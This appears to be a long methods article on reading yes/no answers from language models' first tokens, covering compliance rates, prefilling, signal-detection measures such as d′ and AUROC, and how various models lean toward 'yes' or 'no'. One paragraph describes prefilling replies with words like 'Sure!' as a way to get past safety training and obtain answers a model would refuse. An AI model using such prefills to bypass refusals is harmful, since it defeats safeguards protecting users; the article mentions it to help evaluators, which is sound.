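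On JudgeBench, the Qwen3 judges did not begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, which left 924 non-compliant pairs to analyse. When the order of the two responses was swapped, the forced choice flipped on 829 of these pairs (89.7%) and the written verdict on 439 (47.5%), a difference of 42 points (95% confidence interval 37 to 47). In 827 of the 829 flips, the forced choice went to whichever response came first, so on these pairs it mostly reflected the order of the responses.

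Accuracy changed little, by less than one point in seven of the ten conditions tested and by 6.7 points at most. On the non-compliant pairs, both readouts scored close to chance. Always picking the first response also scores 50%, because the better response comes first in half of the presentations. An evaluator who checked only accuracy would therefore miss a large error in the measured bias.

The study did not test yes/no questions, which have no second order to compare, so the 89.7% does not apply to them, but the mechanism might. If the labels stayed with their positions, as is usual in such prompts, a preference for the first response cannot be distinguished from a preference for the tokens "X", "A" and "1". In a yes/no task, the equivalent would be a fixed preference for "yes" or "no" whenever the model is not about to answer. If a model cannot answer 40 questions, half of which have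 the correct answer "yes", random guessing gets about 20 right. Labelling all 40 "yes" also gets 20 right, but it biases the results strongly toward "yes".

Evidence for the forced-choice effect comes only from Qwen3, because the other two judges had too few non-compliant pairs. None of the judges had more than about 8 billion parameters. The parser was also imperfect, and 88 presentations produced no verdict even on the second attempt, so Villuri and colleagues left them out of both readouts.

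### When the reply contradicts its opening

Villuri and colleagues also checked whether the full reply supported its first token, using 300 compliant pairs per judge. The opening letter disagreed with the final verdict in 15 of 271 readable replies from Qwen3-4B (5.5%), 14 of 257 from Phi-3.5-mini (5.4%), 8 of 285 from Qwen3-8B (2.8%) and none of 300 from Llama-3.1-8B. In a typical disagreement, the reply opened with "X", discussed the two responses and concluded that Y was better.

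These contradiction rates had no relation to compliance. Phi-3.5-mini opened with a verdict on 97.1% of pairs, yet its replies contradicted their opening verdict about as often as Qwen3-4B's did. A high compliance rate therefore rules out most forced choices, but an evaluator still needs a sample of full replies to estimate how often the answer changes later. Llama had no contradictions in 300 replies, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%.

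### Reporting compliance and generating text where needed

Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting the compliance rate with every first-token result. Measuring it requires no labelled data or generated text, but the rate varies so much that an evaluator has to measure it for each combination of model, prompt and task. Changing only the two verdict labels raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 50.6% to 67.6%. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 99.8% on the JudgeBench pairs, but Cappelletti and colleagues, using the same model with a different prompt, found a valid first token on only 9.5% of MMLU questions.

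Another option is to use the first token when it is an answer and generate a reply when it is not. Across the ten conditions, this meant generating text for 1,678 of 11,596 presentations and skipping it for the other 85.5%. This method avoids forcing a yes or no when the first token is neither, but it still accepts a first token that the rest of the reply would contradict. As a result, 0% to 5.5% of the verdicts on compliant pairs would differ from those in a full reply.

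This mixed method has a drawback for yes/no questions with a fitted threshold, because a single written reply gives a label but no yes-score to compare with the threshold. The evaluator can accept the written label, or sample several replies and use the share of "yes" answers as the score. That share is a different kind of score from a first-token probability, and it may need its own threshold.

### Prefilling the start of the reply

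Prefilling the start of the model's reply makes an answer token more likely to come next, because the model continues the supplied words as if it had written them. Mills and colleagues prefilled "Answer:". Cappelletti and colleagues prefilled "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and then read the next token as usual. They tested eight models on 14 multiple-choice benchmarks.

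Prefilling raised average accuracy by between 1.8 points (Ministral-8B) and 25.9 points (Gemma-2-9B). Adding "Please answer only with" and the list of options to the prompt was less reliable and sometimes lowered accuracy. Prefilling also lowered accuracy in some cases. On Moral Stories, a test of moral decisions, Gemma-7B's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 64.3%.

For four of the models, Cappelletti and colleagues also report how often the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was a valid option letter. Social IQa is a set of questions about everyday social situations.

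| Model | MMLU, no prefill | MMLU, prefilled | Social IQa, no prefill | Social IQa, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 69.6% | 99.9% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 90.9% | 99.4% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 56.5% | 53.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 35.7% | 93.3% |

Prefilling nearly solved the problem for Llama, but Phi-4 still opened with something other than an answer on most MMLU questions. The evaluator therefore has to measure compliance again after adding the prefix, and also recheck the token set, because the answer now comes in the middle of a line, as it did with LLaVA.

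Llama's results also show that a forced choice can be informative. Without prefilling, only 9.5% of its first tokens on MMLU were valid, but comparing the probabilities of the option letters still gave 63.1% accuracy, against 68.4% with prefilling. Guessing among four options would give 25%. Perhaps Llama could already answer and was only going to write a short preamble first, while the Qwen3 judges still had to work through the problems. Low compliance is a reason to test the scores, but they may still be useful.

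A prefix helped much less in a large test on simulated surveys. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, had ten models predict real people's political answers from their personal details, producing 32 million responses. Adding "My answer is" matched individuals significantly better than a plain first-token readout on one of four surveys and slightly worse on another. On three of the surveys, the best method was to make the model fill in a field of structured text from a list of permitted answers. Ahnert and colleagues advise against token probabilities for this purpose, but they measured success by agreement with human respondents and leave open whether the result extends to benchmarks. The permitted-answer method also resembles prefilling, since the model chooses an answer after a fixed opening, so the wording and format of that opening may matter a great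 deal.

Prefilling can also hide behaviour the evaluator wants to know about. It began as a way to get around safety training by starting the reply with words such as "Sure!", so that the model would continue instead of refusing. A prefilled readout can therefore give a clear "yes" on a question the model would normally refuse. Prefilling also prevents any reasoning the model would have done before answering. An evaluator who also records compliance without the prefix can still identify these items.

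Some commercial models do not allow prefilling the response. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* describes the technique but excludes it when extended thinking is on. According to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it at all.

### Whether text or probability is the right measurement

Wang and colleagues recommend inspecting the written answer because that is what users receive. *Language in vivo vs. in silico* makes a similar case for asking models questions and analysing their answers, arguing that this continues decades of experiments with people. On this view, a first-token probability that never affects the written answer is not part of the behaviour being tested.

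Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, argue that a model's answers to questions can hide its knowledge. To test grammar, they directly measured the probabilities a model assigned to "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They also asked the model whether each sentence was good English, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Across six models and several tasks, the direct measurement nearly always did as well or better. Answering the question requires interpreting it and reporting a judgement as well as knowing the grammar, so a wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks that knowledge.

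Hu and Levy compared asking a model a question with measuring the probability it gives a whole sentence. Asking the question did worse, and that method was itself a first-token readout, so the result gives little support to first-token readouts. They did not compare the yes-score with a written reply.

The two methods were also tested differently. Sentence probability only had to rank the two sentences in a pair, while the yes/no method had to label each sentence separately with a cut-off at 0.5. A model that leaned toward "yes" would mislabel bad sentences even if it always gave them lower yes-scores than the good ones. In *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024) removed this difference by comparing the yes-scores within each pair. On English pairs, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 88.9%, against 77.1% with plain sentence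 probabilities. The yes-score was the best of nine methods for five of six models. It did worse than sentence probability for the version of Llama-3 without instruction tuning (73.6% against 79.6%), and another method did best on Chinese. Ide and colleagues also used newer models than Hu and Levy, so dropping the cut-off may explain only part of the improvement.

Model size also seems to affect which method is more accurate. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared 21 models' sentence probabilities with their answers to questions. Sentence probabilities were more accurate in models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, and answers were more accurate in models of that size or larger. The two agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. For judgements of event plausibility,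 *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) found that probabilities were consistent across models but prompting was "hit-or-miss".

A related dispute concerned whether a single threshold can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (*Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, 2023) asked three models about 80 sentences, ten times each, and reported that the models leaned toward "yes" and discriminated poorly. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (*Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, 2024) replied that sentence probabilities gave perfect or nearly perfect results on matched pairs for all but one construction, which people also got wrong more often than not. Leivada, Günther and Dentella (*Reply to Hu et al*, 2024) objected that people can judge a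 sentence without seeing the other sentence in its pair. They argued that if probability tracked grammar, some probability threshold should separate the two groups. The best threshold they found was right only 60% of the time for one model and 58% for the other.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, accept that grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlap in probability. They explain that a sentence's probability depends on how likely its message is, as well as on its grammar. GPT-2, an early language model, assigns a lower probability to the correct "The moons emerge" than to the incorrect "The moon emerge", presumably because people usually write about a single moon. Comparing sentences with nearly the same message removes most of this effect. In their tests, models ranked about 80% of matched pairs correctly, but the AUROC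 over all sentences never exceeded 0.75.

An evaluator who labels questions one at a time faces the problem that Leivada and colleagues raised, because the yes-score has to be comparable across unrelated questions and good results on matched pairs do not guarantee that. The yes-score at least depends on the question itself, while sentence probability also depends on how common the message is. The evaluator still has to test on unpaired items whether one threshold works for all the questions.

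The right measurement therefore depends on the claim. A claim about what users will see, including how often a model refuses, requires written replies. For sorting items that have known correct answers, the better method is the one that labels held-out items more accurately. A first-token score can be useful for this even when it poorly predicts what the model would write.

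## How a lean toward "yes" distorts accuracy

A model can get labels wrong because its yes-scores rank the questions badly, or because they rank the questions well but the threshold is in the wrong place. Accuracy doesn't distinguish these causes, but signal detection theory measures them separately. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of radiologists who classified the same X-ray differently. Researchers found that they disagreed because some said "yes" more readily than others.

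### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory assumes that each item produces some amount of evidence, and that the observer answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Experimenters can't observe this evidence directly in people, but in a first-token readout it is the log-odds s, which the evaluator can record for every item.

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average score of the yes-items and the average score of the no-items, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut relative to the midpoint between those two averages, also in standard deviations. Stanislaw and Todorov's formulas need only the two rates:

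d′ = z(true-positive rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(true-positive rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The false-alarm rate is the share of no-items labelled "yes", or 1 minus the true-negative rate. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A negative c means a lean toward "yes", and a positive c a lean toward "no". The formulas hold if both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same standard deviation.

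Under that assumption, d′ also determines the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly drawn yes-item scores higher than a randomly drawn no-item. The yes-item's score minus the no-item's score follows a bell curve with mean d′ and standard deviation √2, so it is positive with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the share of the standard bell curve below a given value. A d′ of 2 gives an AUROC of 0.92.

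Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, shows how much the criterion can affect accuracy when d′ stays the same. Two people take a memory test with 25 faces they have seen and 25 new ones. One recognises 84% of the old faces and rejects 84% of the new ones, while the other recognises 98% of the old faces but rejects only 50% of the new ones. Both have a d′ of 2. Their average scores differ, at 84% and 74%, only because the second person's criterion is one standard deviation lower.

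### A good ranking with accuracy close to guessing

If the model leaned further toward "yes" on the same invented set of 200 questions, both bell curves might move up by 0.5. The log-odds would then centre on 3 for the yes-items and 1 for the no-items, still with a standard deviation of 1.

The usual cut-off, s = 0, is three standard deviations below the average yes-item, so the true-positive rate is Φ(3), or 99.9%. It is only one standard deviation below the average no-item, so the model correctly labels just 15.9% of no-items "no". The model labels 92% of questions "yes", and its accuracy is 57.9%. The formulas give a d′ of 2 and a c of −2.

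Moving the curves up by 0.5 cut accuracy from 65% to 58% but did not change the ranking, so the AUROC is still 0.92. An evaluator who saw only the 57.9% accuracy would probably conclude that the model knows very little about these questions, since flipping a coin would give 50%.

Real models show gaps of this size. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had three chat models solve problems from GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (competition mathematics), then asked each model whether its own solution was correct. They compared the yes/no verdict with the yes-score from the same forward pass. The last column below is calculated from their AUROC. It gives the balanced accuracy that a well-placed threshold would reach if the scores for correct and incorrect solutions formed two bell curves of equal width.

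| Model | Problems | Balanced accuracy of the verdict | AUROC of the yes-score | Balanced accuracy possible with that AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 0.703 | 0.848 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.582 | 0.873 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 0.545 | 0.697 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | MATH | 0.602 | 0.822 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 0.614 | 0.848 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.522 | 0.696 | 0.64 |

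Qwen2.5's balanced accuracy on GSM8K is very close to the invented model's 0.579. The last column matters because AUROC and balanced accuracy are on different scales, and balanced accuracy is below the AUROC even with the best threshold. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the poorly placed threshold would explain about 0.21 of the 0.29 gap between the two. This estimate is rough because it assumes that scores follow bell curves, and real scores may not.

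However, a model with poor accuracy can also have a poor ranking. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and used the log-odds of the two answer words as the score. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so its labels revealed almost nothing about its ranking. Across all 36 conditions, the d′ of the log-odds ranged from 1.64 to −1.01, and the lowest value corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.24. A lean toward one answer cannot push the AUROC below 0.5, because it shifts all the scores together and leaves their order unchanged. The models that fell below 0.5 ranked the texts backwards, so no threshold would have helped.

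### The same model on different mixes of questions

Accuracy weights the two rates by prevalence:

accuracy = prevalence × true-positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × true-negative rate

If 90% of the questions are yes-items, the invented model scores 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.159, or 91.5%. That is only 1.5 percentage points better than a program that always prints "yes". If only 10% are yes-items, the model scores 0.1 × 0.999 + 0.9 × 0.159, or 24.3%.

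In the extreme case, "yes" is the correct answer to every item on a test. Wixted's example is a memory test that shows people only faces they have seen before. Someone with complete amnesia who says "yes" every time scores 100%. He calls this design a surprisingly common mistake in the psychology literature, and a benchmark that checks only whether a model confirms true statements would repeat it.

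A lean toward "yes" lowers accuracy most when few items are truly "yes". Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025), in *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, asked Llama-3.2-3B whether the abstracts of clinical studies supported given claims. It recognised 97.6% of the supported claims, but its accuracy was only 49.1%. Their figures imply that about 26% of the claims were supported, so always answering "false" would have scored about 74%. They then had the model compare claims two at a time and built a ranking from the results. That ranking had an AUROC of 0.852, and its accuracy at the best threshold was 82.3%. This accuracy is somewhat inflated because they chose the threshold on the same data. The ranking also came from comparisons, so the model's yes-scores might not have performed as well.

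### What each measure reveals

The table sets the invented model beside a program that always answers "yes".

| Labels from | Yes-items in the test | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 | AUROC | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model | 10% | 24.3% | 57.9% | 0.209 | 0.92 | 85.7% |
| Always "yes" | 10% | 10.0% | 50.0% | 0.182 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Invented model | 50% | 57.9% | 57.9% | 0.703 | 0.92 | 92.0% |
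| Always "yes" | 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.667 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Invented model | 90% | 91.5% | 57.9% | 0.955 | 0.92 | 98.3% |
| Always "yes" | 90% | 90.0% | 50.0% | 0.947 | 0.50 | 100% |

Balanced accuracy removes the effect of prevalence and is 50% for any model that always gives the same answer. It still depends on the threshold, and it doesn't show whether the model leans toward "yes" or "no". A mirror-image model whose log-odds centre on −1 for yes-items and −3 for no-items labels nearly everything "no", yet its balanced accuracy is also 57.9%.

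On a balanced test, these two models rank the questions equally well and make the same number of mistakes, but the one that leans toward "yes" gets an F1 of 0.703 and the one that leans equally toward "no" gets 0.274. The scores differ because F1 doesn't count correct "no" answers. Always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 2 × prevalence / (1 + prevalence), which is 0.667 on a balanced test, so an F1 of 0.70 there is barely better than no judgement at all. A reader who is used to accuracy could easily mistake it for a respectable score.

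AUROC has the opposite weakness because it does not depend on where the cut is set. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, had language models rate interviews for symptoms of depression and flagged everyone whose total reached 10. In typical set-ups, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had similar AUROCs, 0.81 and 0.80. Out of 100 people, 30 of whom screened positive on a questionnaire, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, for an accuracy of 78%, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss 1, for an accuracy of 48%. These were symptom ratings, not yes-scores, but a cut turns both into labels in the same way. A clinic that worries most about missed cases might even prefer Mistral, but it could not tell that from the AUROCs.

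AUROC also averages over every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use. Gulati and Wunder compared Qwen2.5's yes-score on GSM8K with a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The yes-score had an AUROC of 0.873 and the classifier 0.858, too close to tell which was better. When they flagged only the 5% of solutions with the lowest scores, the yes-score caught 30.8% of the wrong solutions and the classifier caught 40.2%.

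An evaluator also has to check whether an AUROC was computed from probabilities or from yes/no labels, because with labels it depends on the threshold. Labels have only two values, so many pairs of a positive and a negative example tie, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is then TPR × TNR + ½ × [TPR × (1 − TNR) + (1 − TPR) × TNR], where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. This simplifies to ½ × (TPR + TNR), which is balanced accuracy at that threshold.

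The yes-rate is the quickest way to spot a lean, but it has to be compared with the prevalence, the share of yes-items in the test. A yes-rate of 92% is a sign of a strong lean on a balanced test, but is about right when 90% of the items are yes-items. The yes-rate also doesn't measure ability, since random answers give a yes-rate of 50%, which matches the prevalence on a balanced test.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports AUROC instead of accuracy for single sentences, on the grounds that a threshold on sentence probability is hard to set and some of its test sets are unbalanced. This is reasonable for a study of what models represent, but anyone who will use the labels also needs the true-positive and true-negative rates. Those two rates and the prevalence are enough to calculate accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1 and the yes-rate.

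### When only the labels are available

Published results often give the two rates but no scores. d′ and c can still be calculated from the rates, but a strong lean makes these estimates unreliable. With 100 yes-items and a true-positive rate of 99.9%, the invented model would label all 100 "yes" about 87% of the time. The measured rate would then be exactly 1, and z(1) is infinite.

Stanislaw and Todorov describe a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of "yes" labels in each group and 1 to the number of items. If the model labels all 100 yes-items and 84 of the 100 no-items "yes", the corrected rates are 100.5/101 and 84.5/101. These give a d′ of 1.60 and a c of −1.78, when the true values are 2 and −2. The labels don't contain enough information to determine how far above the cut the yes-items lie, but the log-odds do.

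Unequal spreads cause a different error. Suppose the no-items have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the yes-items have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A cut at −1 gives a d′ of 1.00, a cut at 1 gives 1.67 and a cut at 2 gives 2.00. The scores are the same in all three cases, so a change in the lean alone would look like a change in sensitivity.

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found spreads at least this unequal in some cases. He asked three models factual questions and scored each answer by the average log-probability of its tokens. The standard deviation for wrong answers was between 0.52 and 0.84 times that for correct ones. Yes-scores may behave differently from these answer scores. Even a version of d′ that allows for unequal spreads disagreed with the AUROC about which model was better. Mistral-7B had a higher d′ than Llama-3-8B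 (1.97 against 1.39), but Llama had the higher AUROC (0.773 against 0.713). Mistral's d′ changed a good deal with the way Cacioli grouped the scores and its AUROC hardly did, which is a good reason to prefer the AUROC when the scores are available.

The criterion also depends on the questions. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* that a c computed from ordinary labels is relative to the mix of examples in one benchmark. If the no-items in the invented set were harder, and their average log-odds were 2 instead of 1, the midpoint would move from 2 to 2.5 and c would go from −2 to −2.5. The model would appear to lean more toward "yes", although it had not changed.

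### Comparing models whose leans differ

A weaker model can score higher than the invented model on accuracy if its threshold is better placed. Suppose the weaker model has a d′ of 1 and a cut exactly at its midpoint. Its AUROC is only 0.76, but it answers 69.1% of both yes-items and no-items correctly, so its accuracy is 69.1% on any mix of questions. On a balanced test, that is 11 points higher than the invented model's accuracy. The invented model scores higher once yes-items make up more than about 63% of the test. A leaderboard based on accuracy could therefore put either model first, depending on the share of yes-items, which the benchmark's designers may have chosen for unrelated reasons.

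Models with similar accuracy can also err in opposite directions. Dong and colleagues looked at When2Call, a benchmark in which a model decides whether a request needs an external tool. Gemma-2-9b reached a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini reached 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The two models need opposite corrections, which balanced accuracy alone does not show.

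Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, provide a case where the choice of measure changes the order. They asked vision-language models whether an object was in a picture, using 500 ordinary images and 500 copies with the object blacked out. Ten of the eleven models said "yes" more than half the time. Here are three of them, with d′ and c calculated from the published rates:

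| Model | True-positive rate | True-negative rate | Accuracy | F1 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4% | 49.0% | 72.2% | 0.774 | 1.66 | −0.86 |
| InternVL2-8B | 84.8% | 64.2% | 74.5% | 0.769 | 1.39 | −0.33 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88.4% | 94.2% | 91.3% | 0.910 | 2.77 | +0.19 |

InternVL2 has higher accuracy, but LLaVA has higher F1 and d′. LLaVA may therefore separate the two kinds of image better but have lower accuracy because it leans more strongly toward "yes". The evidence for this is weak, since each d′ has a standard error of about 0.1 and unequal spreads could explain the rest of the difference. Qwen2-VL-2B is far enough ahead that no plausible correction for the lean would change its rank.

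The same confusion affects before-and-after comparisons of a single model. Dong and colleagues pushed copies of four models toward acting, then trained the original models to imitate those copies. The training moved the criterion but did not significantly change sensitivity. On other benchmarks, accuracy rose for models that had been too reluctant to act and fell for those that had been too ready. A new prompt or training method may therefore raise accuracy merely by moving the scores relative to the threshold. An evaluator who has the yes-scores can check for this by computing the AUROC before and after the change.

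## Which models lean toward "yes" or "no", and why

Many chat models lean toward "no", despite their reputation for agreeing with whatever a question suggests. The direction can change with the task or the wording, so an evaluator has to measure the lean on questions like the ones in the test.

### Both directions on one logic test

In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 yes/no questions about words such as "probably" and "might". For example, they told the models that Savir must be at the party and asked whether it is true that he will probably be there. That conclusion is valid, so the correct answer is yes. In other questions the conclusion is invalid, such as one that goes from "might" to "probably". Each question also has a negated version, such as "Is it false that...?", which reverses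 the correct answer. The researchers took the first token of the reply as the answer and turned off reasoning wherever the model allowed it.

They calculated accuracy separately for yes-items and no-items, giving valid and invalid conclusions equal weight. The lean is the accuracy on yes-items minus the accuracy on no-items, so it is +1 for a model that always says "yes" and −1 for one that always says "no". They call the lower of the two accuracies the competence floor. A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, and one that guesses randomly has a floor of about 0.5. Only 9 of the 29 models exceeded 0.5. The table shows a selection.

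| Model | Accuracy on yes-items | Accuracy on no-items | Lean | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 93.8% | 9.5% | +0.84 | 0.095 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 94.8% | 21.8% | +0.73 | 0.218 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.0% | 29.8% | +0.42 | 0.298 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.3% | 64.2% | +0.10 | 0.642 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 46.9% | +0.03 | 0.469 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.5% | 87.1% | −0.20 | 0.675 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.0% | 81.6% | −0.25 | 0.570 |
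| Qwen3 14B | 37.7% | 77.1% | −0.39 | 0.377 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 28.7% | 88.6% | −0.60 | 0.287 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 23.3% | 89.5% | −0.66 | 0.233 |

Fifteen models leaned toward "yes" and fourteen toward "no", although three of the 29 were within 0.03 of zero. Knowing the model family does not help much. In order of size, the six Qwen3 models had leans of +0.84, +0.53, −0.57, +0.28, −0.39 and −0.17. (The third of these, the 4B model, had to answer in a restricted format, because otherwise it often gave neither answer.)

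The competence floor equals balanced accuracy minus half the size of the lean, so a strong lean lowers it however well the model ranks the questions. For example, the invented model with log-odds centred on 3 and 1 has an AUROC of 0.92 but a floor of only 0.159. The result for the 29 models therefore means that few of them gave useful labels at the usual cut-off. Some of the others might do much better with a different threshold, but Llama 3.1 8B probably would not, because it had almost no lean and was still close to guessing.

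The wording of a negation could reverse a model's lean. Hasan and colleagues compared questions containing "incorrect" or "invalid" with the same questions containing "not correct" or "not valid". In both versions, the correct answer is "yes" for about 27% of the questions. Opus 4.7 said "yes" to 10.0% of the questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and to 66.4% of those with "not", and its accuracy fell from 78.1% to 20.8%. These figures imply that, with "not", it said "yes" to about 81% of the questions where the correct answer was "no", but to only 26% of those where it was "yes". People often use "Is it not correct that...?" to invite agreement, so Opus may have said "yes" to mean that the statement was correct. If so, a lean toward "yes" doesn't fully explain the errors, because Opus also read the question differently from the researchers.

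### Asking the question both ways

A model's "no" answer may reflect its judgement or a lean toward the word "no". Asking the reverse question can help to separate the two. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) did this with moral dilemmas in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. In one everyday example, a roommate needs help while you are on an important call. A model that simply prefers doing nothing should answer "no" to leaving the call and "yes" to staying on it, while a model that leans toward "no" may answer "no" to both.

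404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that reversing the question in dilemmas adapted from Reddit made a difference of 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models. Most of the models leaned toward "no", but the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists GPT-4o as an exception.

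*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether language models share the human tendency to agree with survey statements. Braun gave five models 37,975 question variations on legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral version asked the model to choose between two options, such as whether a contract clause was "Valid" or "Void". Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether it disagreed. In English, the plain yes/no question produced 31% to 203% more answers equivalent to the second option (here, "Void") than the neutral version did. Braun concluded that the models lean toward the word "no", even when "no" means agreement.

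His counts do not support that conclusion. He compared the number of "no" answers in the "disagree" version with the number of times the model had chosen the second option in the neutral version. But "no, I don't disagree" means the first option, so the comparison should be with the first option's count. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" 1,390 times, a large decrease from the 2,915 times it had chosen the first option. It looked like a large increase because he compared it with the 479 times the model had chosen the second.

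The "agree" and "disagree" versions are better compared with each other. If a model answers consistently, its shares of "yes" to the two versions add up to 100%, so their average is 50%. Braun's English counts give these results:

| Model | "Yes" to "agree" | "Yes" to "disagree" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.1% | 59.0% | 63.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 41.7% | 78.4% | 60.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 75.3% | 52.7% | 64.0% |
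| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.0% | 92.1% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 56.5% | 49.1% |

Four of the five models leaned toward "yes" on this pair of questions, and GPT-4o hardly leaned at all. The prompts always offered "Yes" before "No", so these four models may have favored whichever option came first. All five models chose the first option less often when Braun replaced the neutral version's two named options with a yes/no question, which is what remains of his finding. That option also came first in the neutral version, which may have inflated its share there.

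### The word, its position and the verdict

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these effects by changing one feature of the question at a time. The study ran 1.35 million trials on ten commercial models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, with various reasoning settings. It used 20 moral dilemmas, most taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues. The main analysis covers 18, because some models refused the other two. In each dilemma, one course of action breaks a moral rule for the greater good. The prompt asks "Do you APPROVE" or "Do you OPPOSE" that action, and tells the model to answer only yes or no.

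Let p₊ be the share of trials in which the model supports the action when "yes" means support, and p₋ the share in which it supports the action when "no" means support. Huang combines them in two ways:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Suppose a model says "yes" to "approve" in 30% of trials and "no" to "oppose" in 80%. Then p₊ is 0.30 and p₋ is 0.80, so z is 0.10 and b is −0.50. Support for the action, which z measures on a scale from −1 to 1, is slightly positive. The value of b measures the pull toward "yes", so −0.50 is a strong pull toward "no". An evaluator who asked only the "approve" question would conclude that the model rejects the action, while one who asked only the "oppose" question would conclude that the model supports it.

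An evaluator with first-token probabilities can do a similar calculation in log-odds. If a lean adds the same amount to the log-odds of "yes" in both versions, the lean is half the sum of the two log-odds, and the support for the action is half their difference. In the example, the log-odds of "yes" are −0.85 for "approve" and −1.39 for "oppose", so the lean is −1.12. Without it, the log-odds for "approve" would be +0.27, or a p of 0.57.

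Reversing the order of the options separates the pull toward a word from the pull toward a position. With "yes or no" in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a b of −0.91. Huang repeated the questions with "no or yes", and the published results imply a b of −0.49. The average, −0.70, is the pull toward the word "no". Half the difference, −0.21, is the pull toward whichever option comes last.

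Even after this step, "yes" is both a word and an affirmative verdict. To separate the two, Huang had the models answer with neutral labels, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no, and varied the meaning of the labels, their order and the verb. Any remaining preference for the affirmative answer is what he calls verdict attachment. These are the results for three models without reasoning:

| Model | Apparent lean | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
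|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 had the largest apparent lean, but this came from the word and its position, and verdict attachment was indistinguishable from zero. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased in the yes/no format but strongly preferred the affirmative verdict when it answered with letters. The preference also appeared with other sets of labels, ranging from +0.16 to +0.42, but it shrank to between +0.07 and +0.13, with confidence intervals that included zero, when Huang reversed the questions by rewriting them instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose". The +0.42 therefore depends partly on how the questions were reversed.

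Luna's near-zero total is the more relevant figure for an evaluator who reads "yes" and "no" directly, because the word and the verdict always come together in that format. Its verdict attachment becomes a problem if the evaluator changes the labels to A and B to try to avoid a lean.

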